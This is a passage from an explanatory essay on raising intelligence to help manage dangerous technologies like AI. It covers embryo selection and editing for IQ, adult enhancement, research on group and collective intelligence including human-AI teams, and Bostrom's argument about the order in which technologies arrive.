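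The parents go through in vitro fertilisation (IVF). The clinic collects eggs, fertilises them, lets the embryos grow for several days and removes a few cells from each. A laboratory reads the DNA in those cells, a company calculates each embryo's score, and the clinic transfers the highest-scoring one. Nobody alters any DNA, so the same parents could have had the same child by chance.

The average gain, compared with picking one of the embryos at random, is

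$$\text{gain}=E_n\times 15\times\sqrt{\frac{R^2}{2}}$$

Here 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and $R^2$ is the share of the variance in IQ that the score explains across the population. The formula halves $R^2$ because siblings' scores have half the variance of unrelated people's scores. $E_n$ is the number of standard deviations by which the best of $n$ random draws from a bell curve exceeds the average. It is about 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. With ten embryos and a score that explains 10% of the variance, the gain is $1.54\times15\times\sqrt{0.05}$, or about 5 points.

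| Variance the score explains | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.8 points | 3.6 points | 5.9 points |
| 10% | 3.9 | 5.2 | 8.4 |
| 14% | 4.6 | 6.1 | 10.0 |
| 19% | 5.4 | 7.1 | 11.6 |
| 50% | 8.7 | 11.5 | 18.8 |

Better polygenic scores and more embryos both increase the gain in intelligence from embryo selection, but with diminishing returns. Doubling the gain takes a score that explains four times as much variance, and choosing from a hundred embryos instead of ten increases the gain by only about 60%.

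The table also assumes that the chosen embryo becomes a child. Often it doesn't, and the clinic moves on to the next one. If a couple has five embryos, each with a 40% chance of leading to a birth, the average gain among couples who do have a child is less than half what the formula gives. With a score that explains 10% of the variance, it falls from 3.9 points to about 1.7. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, the writer Gwern Branwen modelled the whole process for two groups of real IVF patients. He estimated that they would have gained only 0.4 to 0.7 points from the best score available in 2016, which could have added about 3 points with a choice of ten healthy embryos.

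### What the scores can predict

*Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) tested the theory on simulated embryos. It used the DNA of 919 young Greek men who had taken cognitive tests, paired the men at random and simulated ten "children" for each pair. The genetic score explained about 4% of the variance in the men's test results. Choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos gained about 3 IQ points on average, and choosing from five, the typical number from one cycle of IVF, gained about 2.5.

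One family's result could differ widely from the average. Karavani and colleagues also considered a much better hypothetical score, which explained 15% of the variance, and assumed that this score and the parents' IQs together captured every genetic influence. The highest-scoring of ten embryos from average parents would then have an expected IQ of 106, with a 95% chance of an IQ between 88 and 125. About one in four such children would still have an IQ below 100.

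The researchers could test real people only for height, which genetic scores predict much better than they predict intelligence. They had DNA from 28 large families with grown children. Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work* reports that the child with the top score was the tallest in only seven families and was shorter than the family average in five. Picking at random among about ten siblings would have found the tallest in about three families, so the score helped, but not reliably.

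Larger studies will produce better scores, up to a limit. A score can't explain more variance than the variants it measures, and geneticists can estimate that limit before building the score. In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, the geneticist Sasha Gusev uses an estimate from a large study of siblings that puts the limit for IQ at 14% of the variance. The scores available when he wrote explained 4.9%. Even a score that reached the limit would gain about 6 IQ points when selecting from ten embryos. By comparison, he says, a person's result typically changes by 8 points when they retake a test a month later.

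Estimates based on unrelated people are higher. Branwen used 33%, which would allow a gain of about 9 points. But Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*, by the group behind the 2019 study, explains that scores work partly by predicting people's ancestry, or their parents' behaviour and so the home they grew up in. Embryos from one couple have the same ancestry and would grow up in the same home, so that part of the score doesn't help in choosing among them. The Q&A also warns that variants linked to higher IQ are linked to a higher risk of anorexia and autism, so parents selecting for IQ might unknowingly raise those risks.

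Geneticists don't fully understand what the scores measure. Gusev describes an analysis of the UK Biobank, a large British health study, that separated the effect of variants a child inherits from the apparent effect of variants that only the parents carry. For cognitive ability, the two effects were negatively correlated, at about −0.59, as if variants that raised a child's ability when inherited tended to lower it when only the parents carried them. Gusev doubts the effect is real and suspects confounding that nobody has yet identified.

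Nucleus Genomics, an American company, claims larger gains. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) reports that Nucleus launched a new intelligence score in September 2026 and advertised a difference of 14 IQ points, which is the expected gap between the best and worst of ten embryos. The expected gain over an average embryo is about 7 points for the best of ten and about 5 for the best of five. Nucleus tested the score on about 40,000 siblings and says it explains about 19% of the variance between them, which fits the 7 points in the table.

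The company's 19% is higher than Gusev's ceiling of 14%, but the figures measure different things. To estimate the siblings' underlying ability, Nucleus adjusted for the unreliability of the short reasoning test they took. If two-thirds of the variance in test results reflects underlying ability, a genetic score that explains 19% of the variance in ability explains about 13% of the variance in results, which is just under the ceiling. So the claim is possible, and if it is right, there may be little room left for improvement. But the evidence comes from the company's own white paper and covers only people of European ancestry, and genetic scores are generally less accurate for everyone else.

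A week before the launch, the American advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying it could accurately pick out the smartest embryo. The company said it would appeal. In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine had concluded that doctors should not yet use polygenic screening of embryos at all. Stein (2026) reports in *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* that another company, Herasight, screens embryos for IQ, height and longevity, and that experts are wary.

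Even if the 5 points were reliable, they would do little for a problem that may need people more able than Einstein. About one person in 30,000 has an IQ above 160. In a group of children averaging 105, with the usual spread, about one in 8,000 would be above 160, compared with about one in eleven in a group averaging 140. IVF also accounts for only about one in forty American births, so if every child born that way gained 5 points, the national average would rise by about an eighth of a point. Schooling can raise the average more. In 2018 the psychologists Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob estimated that each extra year of education raises IQ by one to five points.

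### Selecting for several generations

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, considered what selection could do once scores became accurate. They assumed that IQ would have a standard deviation of 7.5 points among one couple's embryos, which corresponds to the bottom row of the table. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) reproduces their estimate that the best of ten embryos would gain 11.5 points. The best of a thousand would gain only about 24. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that selection alone was unlikely to have drastic effects within fifty years.

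They expected much more from iterated embryo selection, which would breed several generations in a laboratory before anyone was born:

1. Score a number of embryos and select the best.
2. Take stem cells from those embryos and turn them into sperm and eggs, within six months or less.
3. Combine the sperm and eggs to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until large genetic changes have accumulated.

"Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement" (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) gives upper limits for the IQ gains from repeated embryo selection: 65 points after five rounds of choosing one embryo in ten, and 130 points after ten rounds. Shulman and Bostrom expected the real gains to be smaller, because each round leaves less variation to select from. The limits also assume accurate genetic scores. With a score that explains 10% of the variance in intelligence, each round would add about 5 points, so a gain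 of 30 would take at least six rounds, or about three years.

The second step is the main obstacle, according to *Iterated embryo selection*. Japanese researchers have turned mouse stem cells into eggs that produced healthy pups, but nobody has reported the birth of a child from human eggs made this way. Repeated crossing within a small group also causes inbreeding, so a programme would need many donors or would have to put much of its effort into removing harmful recessive genes. The children would be less closely related to the couples who raised them. Branwen guesses that the first such embryos would cost between $1 million and $100 million, although a programme could spread that cost over many children.

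Scores might also fail for people far outside the range of those whose data were used to build them. A variant that adds a fraction of a point in an average person may add nothing, or do harm, in someone who already has hundreds of similar variants. Breeders have changed farm animals enormously through repeated selection, which suggests that large changes are possible, but broiler chickens grow so fast that many have heart and leg problems. Researchers would learn whether they had avoided such problems in people only as the children grew up.

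### Editing embryos

Selection can use only the variants that the parents carry, whereas editing could in principle add any variant. Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Heritable polygenic editing* that if doctors could change ten disease variants in an embryo at once, the lifetime risk of Alzheimer's disease would fall from 5% to under 0.6%, and that of type 2 diabetes from 10% to 0.2%. The risk of major depression would fall only from 15% to 9%.

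Visscher and colleagues did not model intelligence, which would probably be a harder target. The largest effects in their model were on traits such as cholesterol, for which a few people carry strongly protective variants that nearly everyone else lacks. No known variant has a comparable effect on intelligence. Most variants behind complex traits shift the trait by less than 1% of a standard deviation, or 0.15 points for IQ. A gain of 30 points would then take at least 200 changes.

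All 200 edits would have to be in the right places. A variant may predict intelligence only because people tend to inherit it along with another variant that affects intelligence. Editing the first variant would then achieve nothing. This doesn't matter for embryo selection, because the embryo inherits both. But if researchers had misidentified half of the variants to edit, they would lose half of the gain.

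More changes also raise the risk of damage. If each change had a 1% chance of causing serious harm elsewhere in the genome, only about 13% of embryos with 200 changes would escape such harm. If the chance were 0.1%, about 82% would. Visscher and colleagues say that editing on the scale they modelled is not feasible today, and that researchers know very few causal variants for certain. They think editing tens or hundreds of variants might become technically possible in about 30 years. Some variants that protect against one disease raise the risk of another, and it is hard to predict how a new combination would affect a developing embryo.

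*Human embryo editing against disease is unsafe and unproven*, a 2025 reply in *Nature*, argued that embryo editing carries considerable risk for uncertain benefits, even when used to prevent disease. The case for editing a healthy embryo to raise the child's intelligence is weaker, because the child would bear the same risks without avoiding an illness. Scores of countries and an international treaty prohibit heritable editing, according to Biopolitical Times' *Briefly Noted*.

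So far, scientists have tried embryo editing in people only on a very small scale. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls after he had edited a single gene to try to make them immune to HIV. His experiment, for which he went to prison, showed that edited embryos can become living children, but researchers learned almost nothing from it about how to change hundreds of variants safely.

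### Changing adults

A treatment for adults would avoid the wait for a child to grow up, and it could go to people already known to be good researchers. In *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares list two proposals of this kind and invite biotechnologists to contact them. One proposal is a 2023 analysis in which Denecke and Korpan argue that editing genes in an adult's brain might make that person significantly more intelligent.

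Doctors already use gene editing to treat some adults. The New World describes Casgevy, a therapy for sickle-cell disease that British and American regulators approved in late 2023. Doctors take blood-forming cells out of the patient, edit them and put them back. Nobody has raised an adult's intelligence by gene editing. Doctors can't take out a brain to edit it, so a treatment would have to reach a large share of its roughly 86 billion neurons in place and make many changes in each. Many of the genetic variants that affect intelligence may also act mainly while the brain is developing, in which case changing them at the age of thirty would have little effect.

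The other proposal is to connect the brain to a computer. Paralysed people with electrodes implanted in their brains have moved a cursor by thought, and some who could no longer speak have produced more than sixty words a minute through a computer. These devices replace abilities lost to injury or disease, but none has made a healthy person better at solving problems. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom doubted that implants would help healthy people much, because the eyes already take in information faster than the brain can make sense of it.

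An implant that did some of the reasoning might overcome this limit. But a chip that could reason usefully about alignment would itself be an advanced AI system, and connecting it to a brain would not make it safe.

### The wait for children to grow up

Parents who choose an embryo at the end of 2026 will have a child in 2027, and that child could begin research between the ages of 20 and 25. The stronger methods would take longer, because somebody has to develop them first.

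| Method | Development needed first | When enhanced people could start research |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among a couple's embryos | None, but the gain is small | 2047–2052 |
| Iterated selection | Human sperm and eggs from stem cells, assumed here by 2040, then three years of breeding | 2064–2069 |
| Editing hundreds of variants | About 30 years from 2025 | 2075–2080 |
| Treating adults | A breakthrough that nobody can date | Soon after the treatment worked |

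If an existing technology carried a 1% risk of catastrophe each year, there would be a 22% chance of catastrophe in the 25 years before the first enhanced children started work. This delay makes enhancement less valuable against such dangers, but it would still have some value because most of the risk over a century would come after those 25 years.

Smarter people could come too late to help with AI. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that making people smarter than Einstein would not save anyone from dying in 2028 or 2032, so they want the AI companies shut down first. Even if medical advances from weaker AI systems produced such people sooner, those people probably couldn't solve alignment quickly in an arms race.

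If enhanced researchers needed only ten years to solve alignment, a halt on AI would have to last 30 to 35 years if the programme relied on embryo selection, and about 60 if it relied on editing. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted almost that long, but several countries have acquired nuclear weapons in that time. Yudkowsky and Soares think a single violation of a halt on AI could be fatal, so the halt would have to hold better than the treaty has.

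Yudkowsky and Soares prefer enhanced people to AI systems because people come "pre-aligned". A modestly enhanced person would have much the same brain structure and emotions as anyone else, and the smartest people alive have the same basic social motives as everyone else. They admit that a group of enhanced researchers might try to seize power, but they expect the danger to be manageable if the people are visibly altruistic from the start, become more intelligent only slowly, and work in a well-designed institution.

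These conditions suit adults much better than embryos. Nobody can tell whether an embryo will be altruistic, and a child bred for an extra 40 IQ points has them from birth. A programme could instead enhance many children and recruit the most altruistic once they had grown up, but it would have less control over what the others did with their abilities and would still involve a long wait. Enhancing adults therefore fits Yudkowsky and Soares's safeguards best, but it has the least evidence behind it.

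They invite people who dislike the idea of enhancing humans to support a shutdown of frontier AI anyway, and to argue about the rest later. Enhancement does depend on the halt, though, because if there is no halt and superintelligent AI arrives before about 2050, children born now will have had no chance to help make it safe. Faster biotechnology could make editing work sooner, but the children would still need about two decades to grow up.

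Enhancement could still be worth some money as a hedge. Suppose there is a 20% chance that superintelligent AI will arrive after 2050 even without a halt, and that enhanced researchers would then lower its risk by a quarter. If the risk is otherwise the same whenever the AI arrives, starting now would lower the total risk by about 5%. That would be a good return on a cheap research programme, but ordinary embryo selection probably can't achieve that reduction. Somebody who expects superintelligent AI within ten years, and no halt, would do better to fund alignment researchers who are already adults.

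## Making groups more intelligent than their members

Researchers who are already adults can also become more capable as a group, without new biology. Within weeks, a laboratory can change how its members share information or make decisions. But if the most capable people alive could not manage a danger, a group that only matched them would fail too, so the group has to do better than its best member.

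### Voting on the right answer

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed that a majority can be far more reliable than the people in it. Suppose a safety committee votes on whether an experiment is dangerous, and each member is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. If the number of members $n$ is odd, the chance that the majority is right is

$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

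The formula adds up the chances of every result in which a majority is right. If each member is right 60% of the time, a committee of 101 is right about 98% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the committee is right about 2% of the time, so a large vote can make poor judgement much worse.

Independence is the difficult assumption to satisfy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that a secret ballot doesn't make votes independent, because voters have usually seen the same evidence and learned the same methods. Evidence that misleads one voter therefore tends to mislead the others.

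Suppose the evidence misleads the whole committee in one case out of five, and each member is right 75% of the time in the other four. Each member is still right 60% of the time overall, but the committee can no longer be right more than 80% of the time, however large it is.

| Members | Independent, each right 60% of the time | Independent, each right 40% of the time | Each right 60% of the time, but evidence misleads all in one case in five |
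|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | 68% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% | 77% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 80% |
| 1,001 | nearly 100% | nearly 0% | 80% |

In the last column, eleven members get almost all of the possible benefit, and the next thousand add about three percentage points. The committee would gain more from a new source of evidence. Before the 1954 bomb test, a poll of a thousand physicists who shared the mistaken assumption about lithium would have produced the same wrong prediction of the yield, but a good experiment could have corrected the assumption.

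Adding less able members can also make a committee worse. If one expert is right 90% of the time and two colleagues are each right 60% of the time, a majority vote is right only 79% of the time. About forty such colleagues, all independent, would be needed to match the expert. But if nobody knows which of the three is the expert, choosing one at random gives the right answer only 70% of the time, so the vote is better. A group therefore gains most from voting when it cannot tell who is right.

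### Diversity and ability

Often a group has to estimate a number, such as how many years a vaccine will take. Let the true number be $\theta$, the guesses $x_i$ and their average $\bar{x}$. The diversity prediction theorem, which Scott Page, an expert on complex systems at the University of Michigan, made popular, is then

$$(\bar{x}-\theta)^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i(x_i-\theta)^2-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i(x_i-\bar{x})^2$$

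When a group's guess is the average of its members' guesses, its squared error equals the members' average squared error minus the diversity of their guesses, which is their average squared distance from the group's guess. Suppose a vaccine will take 10 years and three people guess 6, 12 and 15. Their squared errors are 16, 4 and 25, which average 15. The group's guess is 11, and the members' squared distances from it are 25, 1 and 16, which average 14. The group's squared error is therefore 15 − 14 = 1, which is smaller than any member's.

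If they had guessed 16, 22 and 25, the diversity would still be 14, but the group's guess would be 21, with a squared error of 121. The person who guessed 16 would have done much better alone. Disagreement improves an average only to the extent that errors in opposite directions cancel.

Page (2007), in *Making the Difference*, calls it a mathematical fact that diversity matters as much as accuracy in collective predictions. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, objects that diversity and accuracy play unequal roles. If the three people had guessed 0, 12 and 21, diversity would rise from 14 to 74, but the average squared error would rise from 15 to 75, and the group's prediction would be no closer to the truth. If everyone's error falls to zero, however, the group must be right, even though its diversity is also zero.

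*Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (Hong and Page, 2004) makes a bolder claim, stated in its title, and supports it with a simulation. In the simulation, 2,000 points lie in a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100, and the aim is to find the highest. Each problem solver has three jump sizes, for example 1, 5 and 11 steps, and moves whenever a jump leads to a higher point. When one solver gets stuck, the next continues from there. With jumps of up to 12 steps, a team of the ten best individual solvers reached an average value of 92.56, while a team of ten chosen at random reached 94.53. Hong and Page argue that the best solvers did worse as a team because they resemble one another and so get stuck in the same places.

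They also offered a theorem in support, which the mathematician Abigail Thompson considers trivial. Her paper *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* points out that the theorem assumes no solver can always find the best point alone, but some solver can improve on any point short of the best. A team with a copy of every solver must then succeed. She imagines six different solvers, with unlimited copies of each. Fifty drawn at random will almost certainly include all six, while the best fifty out of 10,000 will be fifty copies of the same one. The theorem shows that all the solvers together do better than one of them working alone, an unsurprising result that doesn't show whom to hire.

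Thompson also repeated the simulation with teams that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure. They all did worse than the median of 200 random teams, so diversity in that sense can't explain the result. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) found a simpler explanation in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*. Only twelve jumps exist and each of the ten solvers has three, so nearly half of the random teams had every jump and could search exhaustively. The values were random, so no jump could be much better than another and there was little expertise to find. When they added a staircase of rising values that the right jumps could climb, expert teams generally beat random ones. Random teams had a slight advantage only when the teams were large and the staircase required many different jumps.

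Page says the result holds only for hard problems, with capable people chosen from a large pool. He also requires that, for every solution short of the best, somebody in the pool can improve on it. Whether AI alignment meets this last condition is disputed. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nobody alive can reliably tell a good alignment proposal from a bad one, a more varied team might remain stuck too.

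Discussion makes people's judgements less independent, but it can still make a group more accurate. In 2018 Joaquin Navajas and colleagues reported an experiment with 5,180 people at an event in Buenos Aires. The audience first answered questions individually, such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is, and then some discussed the questions in groups of five. The average of the answers agreed by four groups was more accurate than the average of the thousands of original guesses. Those who talked could share their reasons as well as their numbers, and drop guesses that made no sense.

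### Measuring a group's intelligence

Psychologists infer general intelligence from the fact that people who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others. *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010) looked for the same pattern in groups, using 699 people. In the first experiment, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation. A single statistical factor, called c, accounted for 43% of the variation in the groups' scores, about as much as general intelligence does in individual tests. The groups then played draughts against a computer. Their results correlated at 0.52 with c, but only at 0.18 with their members' average intelligence, which was too weak to distinguish from chance.

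A second experiment, with 152 groups of two to five people, also found a single dominant factor. People with higher intelligence scores did better on an architectural design task when they worked alone, with a correlation of 0.33, but the average intelligence score of a group's members did not reliably predict how well the group did.

Groups had a higher c if their members were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and a lower c if a few people did most of the talking. Groups with more women also scored higher, largely because the women were better at the eyes test. Woolley and colleagues say that a group's intelligence should be much easier to raise than a person's. But they only observed who talked, so their experiments don't show that a chairman could raise c by making people take turns.

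Later evidence for c is weaker. In *g versus c*, Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) combined eight samples totalling 857 groups and found a correlation of 0.26 between c and performance on other tasks, half that of the original draughts result. Earlier reviews had found an average correlation of 0.28 between group performance and members' average intelligence, so c may predict no better than ordinary intelligence tests. Attempts to reproduce c had all succeeded when Woolley or her co-authors were involved, but had all failed at least in part when the researchers were independent. In one independent study, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta found that members' average intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups.

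Riedl, Kim and colleagues, including Woolley, replied with a much larger analysis in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021). It covered 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and strongly supported a general factor, c. How members worked together predicted c better than how skilled they were. But Rowe, Hattie and Munro object in *High-performing teams* (2024) that this analysis included only the researchers' own set of tests and left out published studies that mostly disagreed. Their own results, from 29 groups of students, fitted two factors better than one, but the sample is too small to settle the matter. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (2025), Kommol, Riedl and Woolley found that data from 22 studies fit a hierarchy with three components (memory, attention and reasoning) better than the other models they tried.

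Even if c is real, it measures groups against one another, so a group with a high c could still do worse than its best member. Patrick Laughlin and colleagues tested this in 2006 with 760 students, who had to work out which digit each of ten letters stood for. Groups of three, four or five did better than the best of the same number of people working alone, while pairs did only as well as the better of two. Small groups can therefore beat their best members, at least on puzzles where someone who sees the answer can prove it to the others.

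### Forecasters and chess players

Forecasting is closer to the work of managing a dangerous technology, because nobody can prove the answer in advance. Between 2011 and 2015, an American intelligence research agency ran a tournament in which thousands of volunteers estimated the chances of events such as coups and currency crises. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that the team was 60% more accurate than the official control group in the first year and 78% more accurate in the second. Volunteers in teams were 23% more accurate than those who worked alone. The best 2% or so, whom the organisers called superforecasters, became even more accurate when they worked in teams together.

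The project gave more weight to people with good records and then pushed the average forecast closer to 0 or 100%. Suppose five people start at even odds, and each has a different piece of evidence that would justify a forecast of 70%. Two of them together should forecast 84%, and all five together should forecast 99%. But if all five got their evidence from the same article, they should stay at 70%. The right adjustment again depends on how much of their evidence they share.

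Most of these questions had answers within a year, so the organisers could find out who forecast well. They can't get this feedback as quickly from long-term questions about new technology. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, asked 169 superforecasters and experts about threats to humanity, and had them debate in teams. The median superforecaster gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the median expert gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, including this one, superforecasters had on average given the actual results a 9.7% probability, and experts had given them 24.6%.

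In 2026 the institute said recent test results suggested that the median expert on a newer panel was also substantially underestimating AI progress. Forecasters who all extrapolate from the same period of slow progress will mostly err in the same direction, like the three people who guessed 16, 22 and 25. This error is especially dangerous here because anyone relying on the median would think they had more time to prepare than they did.

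A chess game in 1999 shows how much organisation can add to a group's ability. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, played against a team that anyone could join on a Microsoft website. Over 50,000 people from more than 75 countries took part, and they had a day to vote on each move. Four teenagers, all much weaker players than Kasparov, recommended moves. One of them, Irina Krush, gathered analysis from the public forum and published it, so that others could check and extend it. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said he had never put as much effort into a game.

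The World team played far better than nearly all of its members could have alone. In 1996 another champion, Anatoly Karpov, beat an internet crowd in only 32 moves when voters had minutes for each move and little chance to share analysis. The 1999 team had thousands of members, expert advice and chess computers, but it still lost to one man, who also had a computer and could read the team's forum. A government that had to discuss its defences in public would be in a similar position against a terrorist.

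### Adding AI to the group

Groups can now include AI systems. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments. People with AI help did better than people alone, by 0.64 of a standard deviation, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23 of a standard deviation on average. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the person was the stronger partner, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. The results were also better for creating content than for making decisions.

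The losses occur when people overrule a more accurate system without being able to tell when it is wrong. Suppose an AI system is right 90% of the time and a doctor 70% of the time, and the doctor overrules the system in one case in five. If she chooses those cases no better than chance, the pair will be right 86% of the time, less often than the system alone. In a trial that Ethan Goh and colleagues published in 2024, 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored about 90%.

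Combining doctors' and AI models' separate answers works better than letting the doctor decide. In 2025 Nikolas Zöller and colleagues merged diagnoses of more than 2,000 written cases from doctors and five AI models, weighting each by past accuracy. The mixed groups beat groups of only doctors or only AI models, because people and machines made different mistakes. When the models missed a diagnosis, a doctor often got it right. AI models have improved a lot since then, so doctors probably have less to add now. Combining answers may also help little on problems where the people and the models have learned from the same flawed research.

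AI can also replace some of what a colleague provides. In 2024, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues asked 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble to develop new product ideas. People working alone with AI produced ideas about as good as those of pairs working without it.

An AI system can instead act as a mediator. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), by Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes one that was tested with over 5,000 people in Britain. Members of a small group each wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafted several possible group statements, a second model predicted how each member would rank them, and the system presented the statement that won this simulated vote. Members then criticised it, and the language model revised it. Participants preferred the AI's statements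 to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and the groups became less divided.

This might help with treaties, where drafting a text that everyone can accept takes years. But the system is designed to find agreement, not to check facts, so a group that shares a false belief about a virus could agree on a clear and popular statement of it. The participants were also members of the public with no secrets to protect and no power to lose. People may not want such a mediator. In 2025 Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch reported a survey experiment in which 1,850 Germans were less willing to join a discussion if AI would help run it, and expected the discussion to be worse.

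### Work that resists division

Groups gain most from work that people can divide into separate parts and put back together. Suppose a project would take one person 100 days, and 20 of those days are for work that only one person can do. Each extra member also costs the project half a day for explaining and coordinating. With $n$ people, the project takes

$$20+\frac{80}{n}+\frac{n-1}{2}\ \text{days}$$

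Ten people would finish in about 33 days and thirteen in about 32, which is the fastest possible. A hundred people would take 70 days. Better tools for sharing work can reduce the time spent coordinating, and copies of an AI system might reduce it further, but the 20 days would remain.

In 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers invited readers of his blog to help him prove a theorem, in what he called the Polymath project. In 37 days, 27 people wrote about 800 comments, and Gowers announced that they had probably succeeded. They could divide the work because each comment was a small step that others could check without understanding the whole proof.

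Some problems are harder to divide than they look. Suppose three officials are choosing between two designs for a secure laboratory. All three know two advantages of design B. Design A has three advantages, but each official knows a different one. Each sees two reasons for B and one for A, so all three would vote for B, although together they know more reasons for A. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Groups tend to discuss what everyone already knows. In a 2012 review of 65 studies, Li Lu and colleagues found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups in which everybody had all the information.

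Warnings of a catastrophe may well be scattered among different organisations. For example, a hospital might see an odd pneumonia, a supplier might get an unusual order for DNA, and a university might notice that a researcher has stopped coming to work. Thousands of people can collect such reports, but one person or one system has to put them together and work out what they mean.

Science as a whole may have similar limits. In the comments on *Superintelligence 5*, one reader estimates from lists of important discoveries that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He blames the way science is organised, because scientists can't read most of what others publish. A physicist replies that the easy discoveries are gone, and that in his work on graphene each publishable experiment had been far harder than the last. The reader's lists are a poor measure,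 because people tend to remember about the same number of great discoveries from every period. But if the reader is partly right about organisation, better ways to find and combine existing results could help more than another million researchers.

Team size seems to affect the kind of work scientists do. In 2019 Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. Small teams more often produced work that later researchers cited in place of what came before, while large teams more often developed existing ideas. The data can't show that size caused the difference, since people with a new idea may start with fewer colleagues. Still, the findings give little reason to hope that a large enough research programme will produce whatever new idea it needs.

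### Whether corporations are superintelligent

A large corporation can do things that no single person could, such as design every part of a smartphone or run thousands of coffee shops at once. AISafety.info, an introductory website, concludes that corporations are superintelligent only in a limited sense. They are good at work that can be split into pieces one person can handle, but no number of employees could write an operating system in a minute. The site also says that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity, where Einstein succeeded.

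Nobody can run that experiment, but the guess is plausible. A real research company would try to hire Einstein and give him good colleagues, like his friend Marcel Grossmann, who helped him with the geometry. On problems that one mind has to grasp, a corporation is probably about as good as its best employee with plenty of help. This is better than most people could do alone, but well short of what Bostrom calls quality superintelligence.

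Corporations can also be less intelligent than their members. From the early 2000s, General Motors sold cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. Some employees knew that the switch slipped and others knew that airbags were failing, so the company faced a hidden profile. In 2007 a Wisconsin state trooper investigating a fatal crash connected the two facts, which a company with more than 200,000 employees had failed to do. His report reached the company's files, but General Motors didn't recall the cars until 2014. Its compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths.

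Corporations therefore have rather specific strengths in managing dangerous technologies. A drug company would be excellent at testing and making a vaccine once someone had shown it was needed. It would be less reliable at noticing that its own research might be dangerous, particularly if the people who knew the relevant facts worked in different departments and noticing would cost the company money.

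### Whether existential risk is a lack of collective intelligence

The essay *Are All Existential Risks Equivalent to a Lack of General Collective Intelligence?*, on the forum LessWrong, argues that they are. General collective intelligence would be a system that organises people into a single problem-solver with far more general ability than any of its members. According to the essay, existential risks persist because the problems are too complex for people to understand or solve, so in every case people lack a system that would make them intelligent enough to do so. Such a system might even make advanced AI safe, by working out a network of cooperation that tied the AI to everyone's wellbeing.

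The argument depends on complexity always being the obstacle, but the history of dangerous technologies contradicts this. Soviet leaders understood the Biological Weapons Convention and decided to break it. A better system for solving problems together might have helped them hide their weapons programme.

Even if such a system would remove every existential risk, its absence would not be the only cause of those risks. A sprinkler system would stop most house fires, but a fire also needs something that burns, so a family without sprinklers can lower its risk by using fewer candles. Similarly, governments can lower the risk from a virus by restricting who may work on it, without increasing anyone's intelligence.

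The essay proposes an experiment to test whether its system would make groups more capable, but reports no results. The measured gains from organising groups better are much smaller than the essay requires. For example, working in teams made forecasters 23% more accurate. A defender of the essay could reply that general collective intelligence also includes the ability to keep agreements and restrain dangerous members. The essay's claim would then be much closer to the truth, but only because it would define intelligence to include the cooperation that people lack.

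## Relying on AI systems for the greater intelligence

Enhanced researchers are decades away, and better organisation has so far made groups only moderately more capable. AI systems are improving much faster, so they are the most likely source of greater-than-human intelligence this century. AI is also one of the dangerous technologies that people want help managing, so the order in which these technologies arrive matters a lot.

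### The argument from order

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom argued that if superintelligence is possible, somebody will probably build it eventually, so humanity will have to face its risks either way. He added that a superintelligence could help remove other existential risks, such as the use of advanced nanotechnology in war or terrorism. If superintelligence arrives first and is safe, people face only the risk from AI, whereas if nanotechnology arrives first, they face its risk without that help, and any survivors then face the risk from AI as well. Bostrom concluded that the best course seemed to be to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

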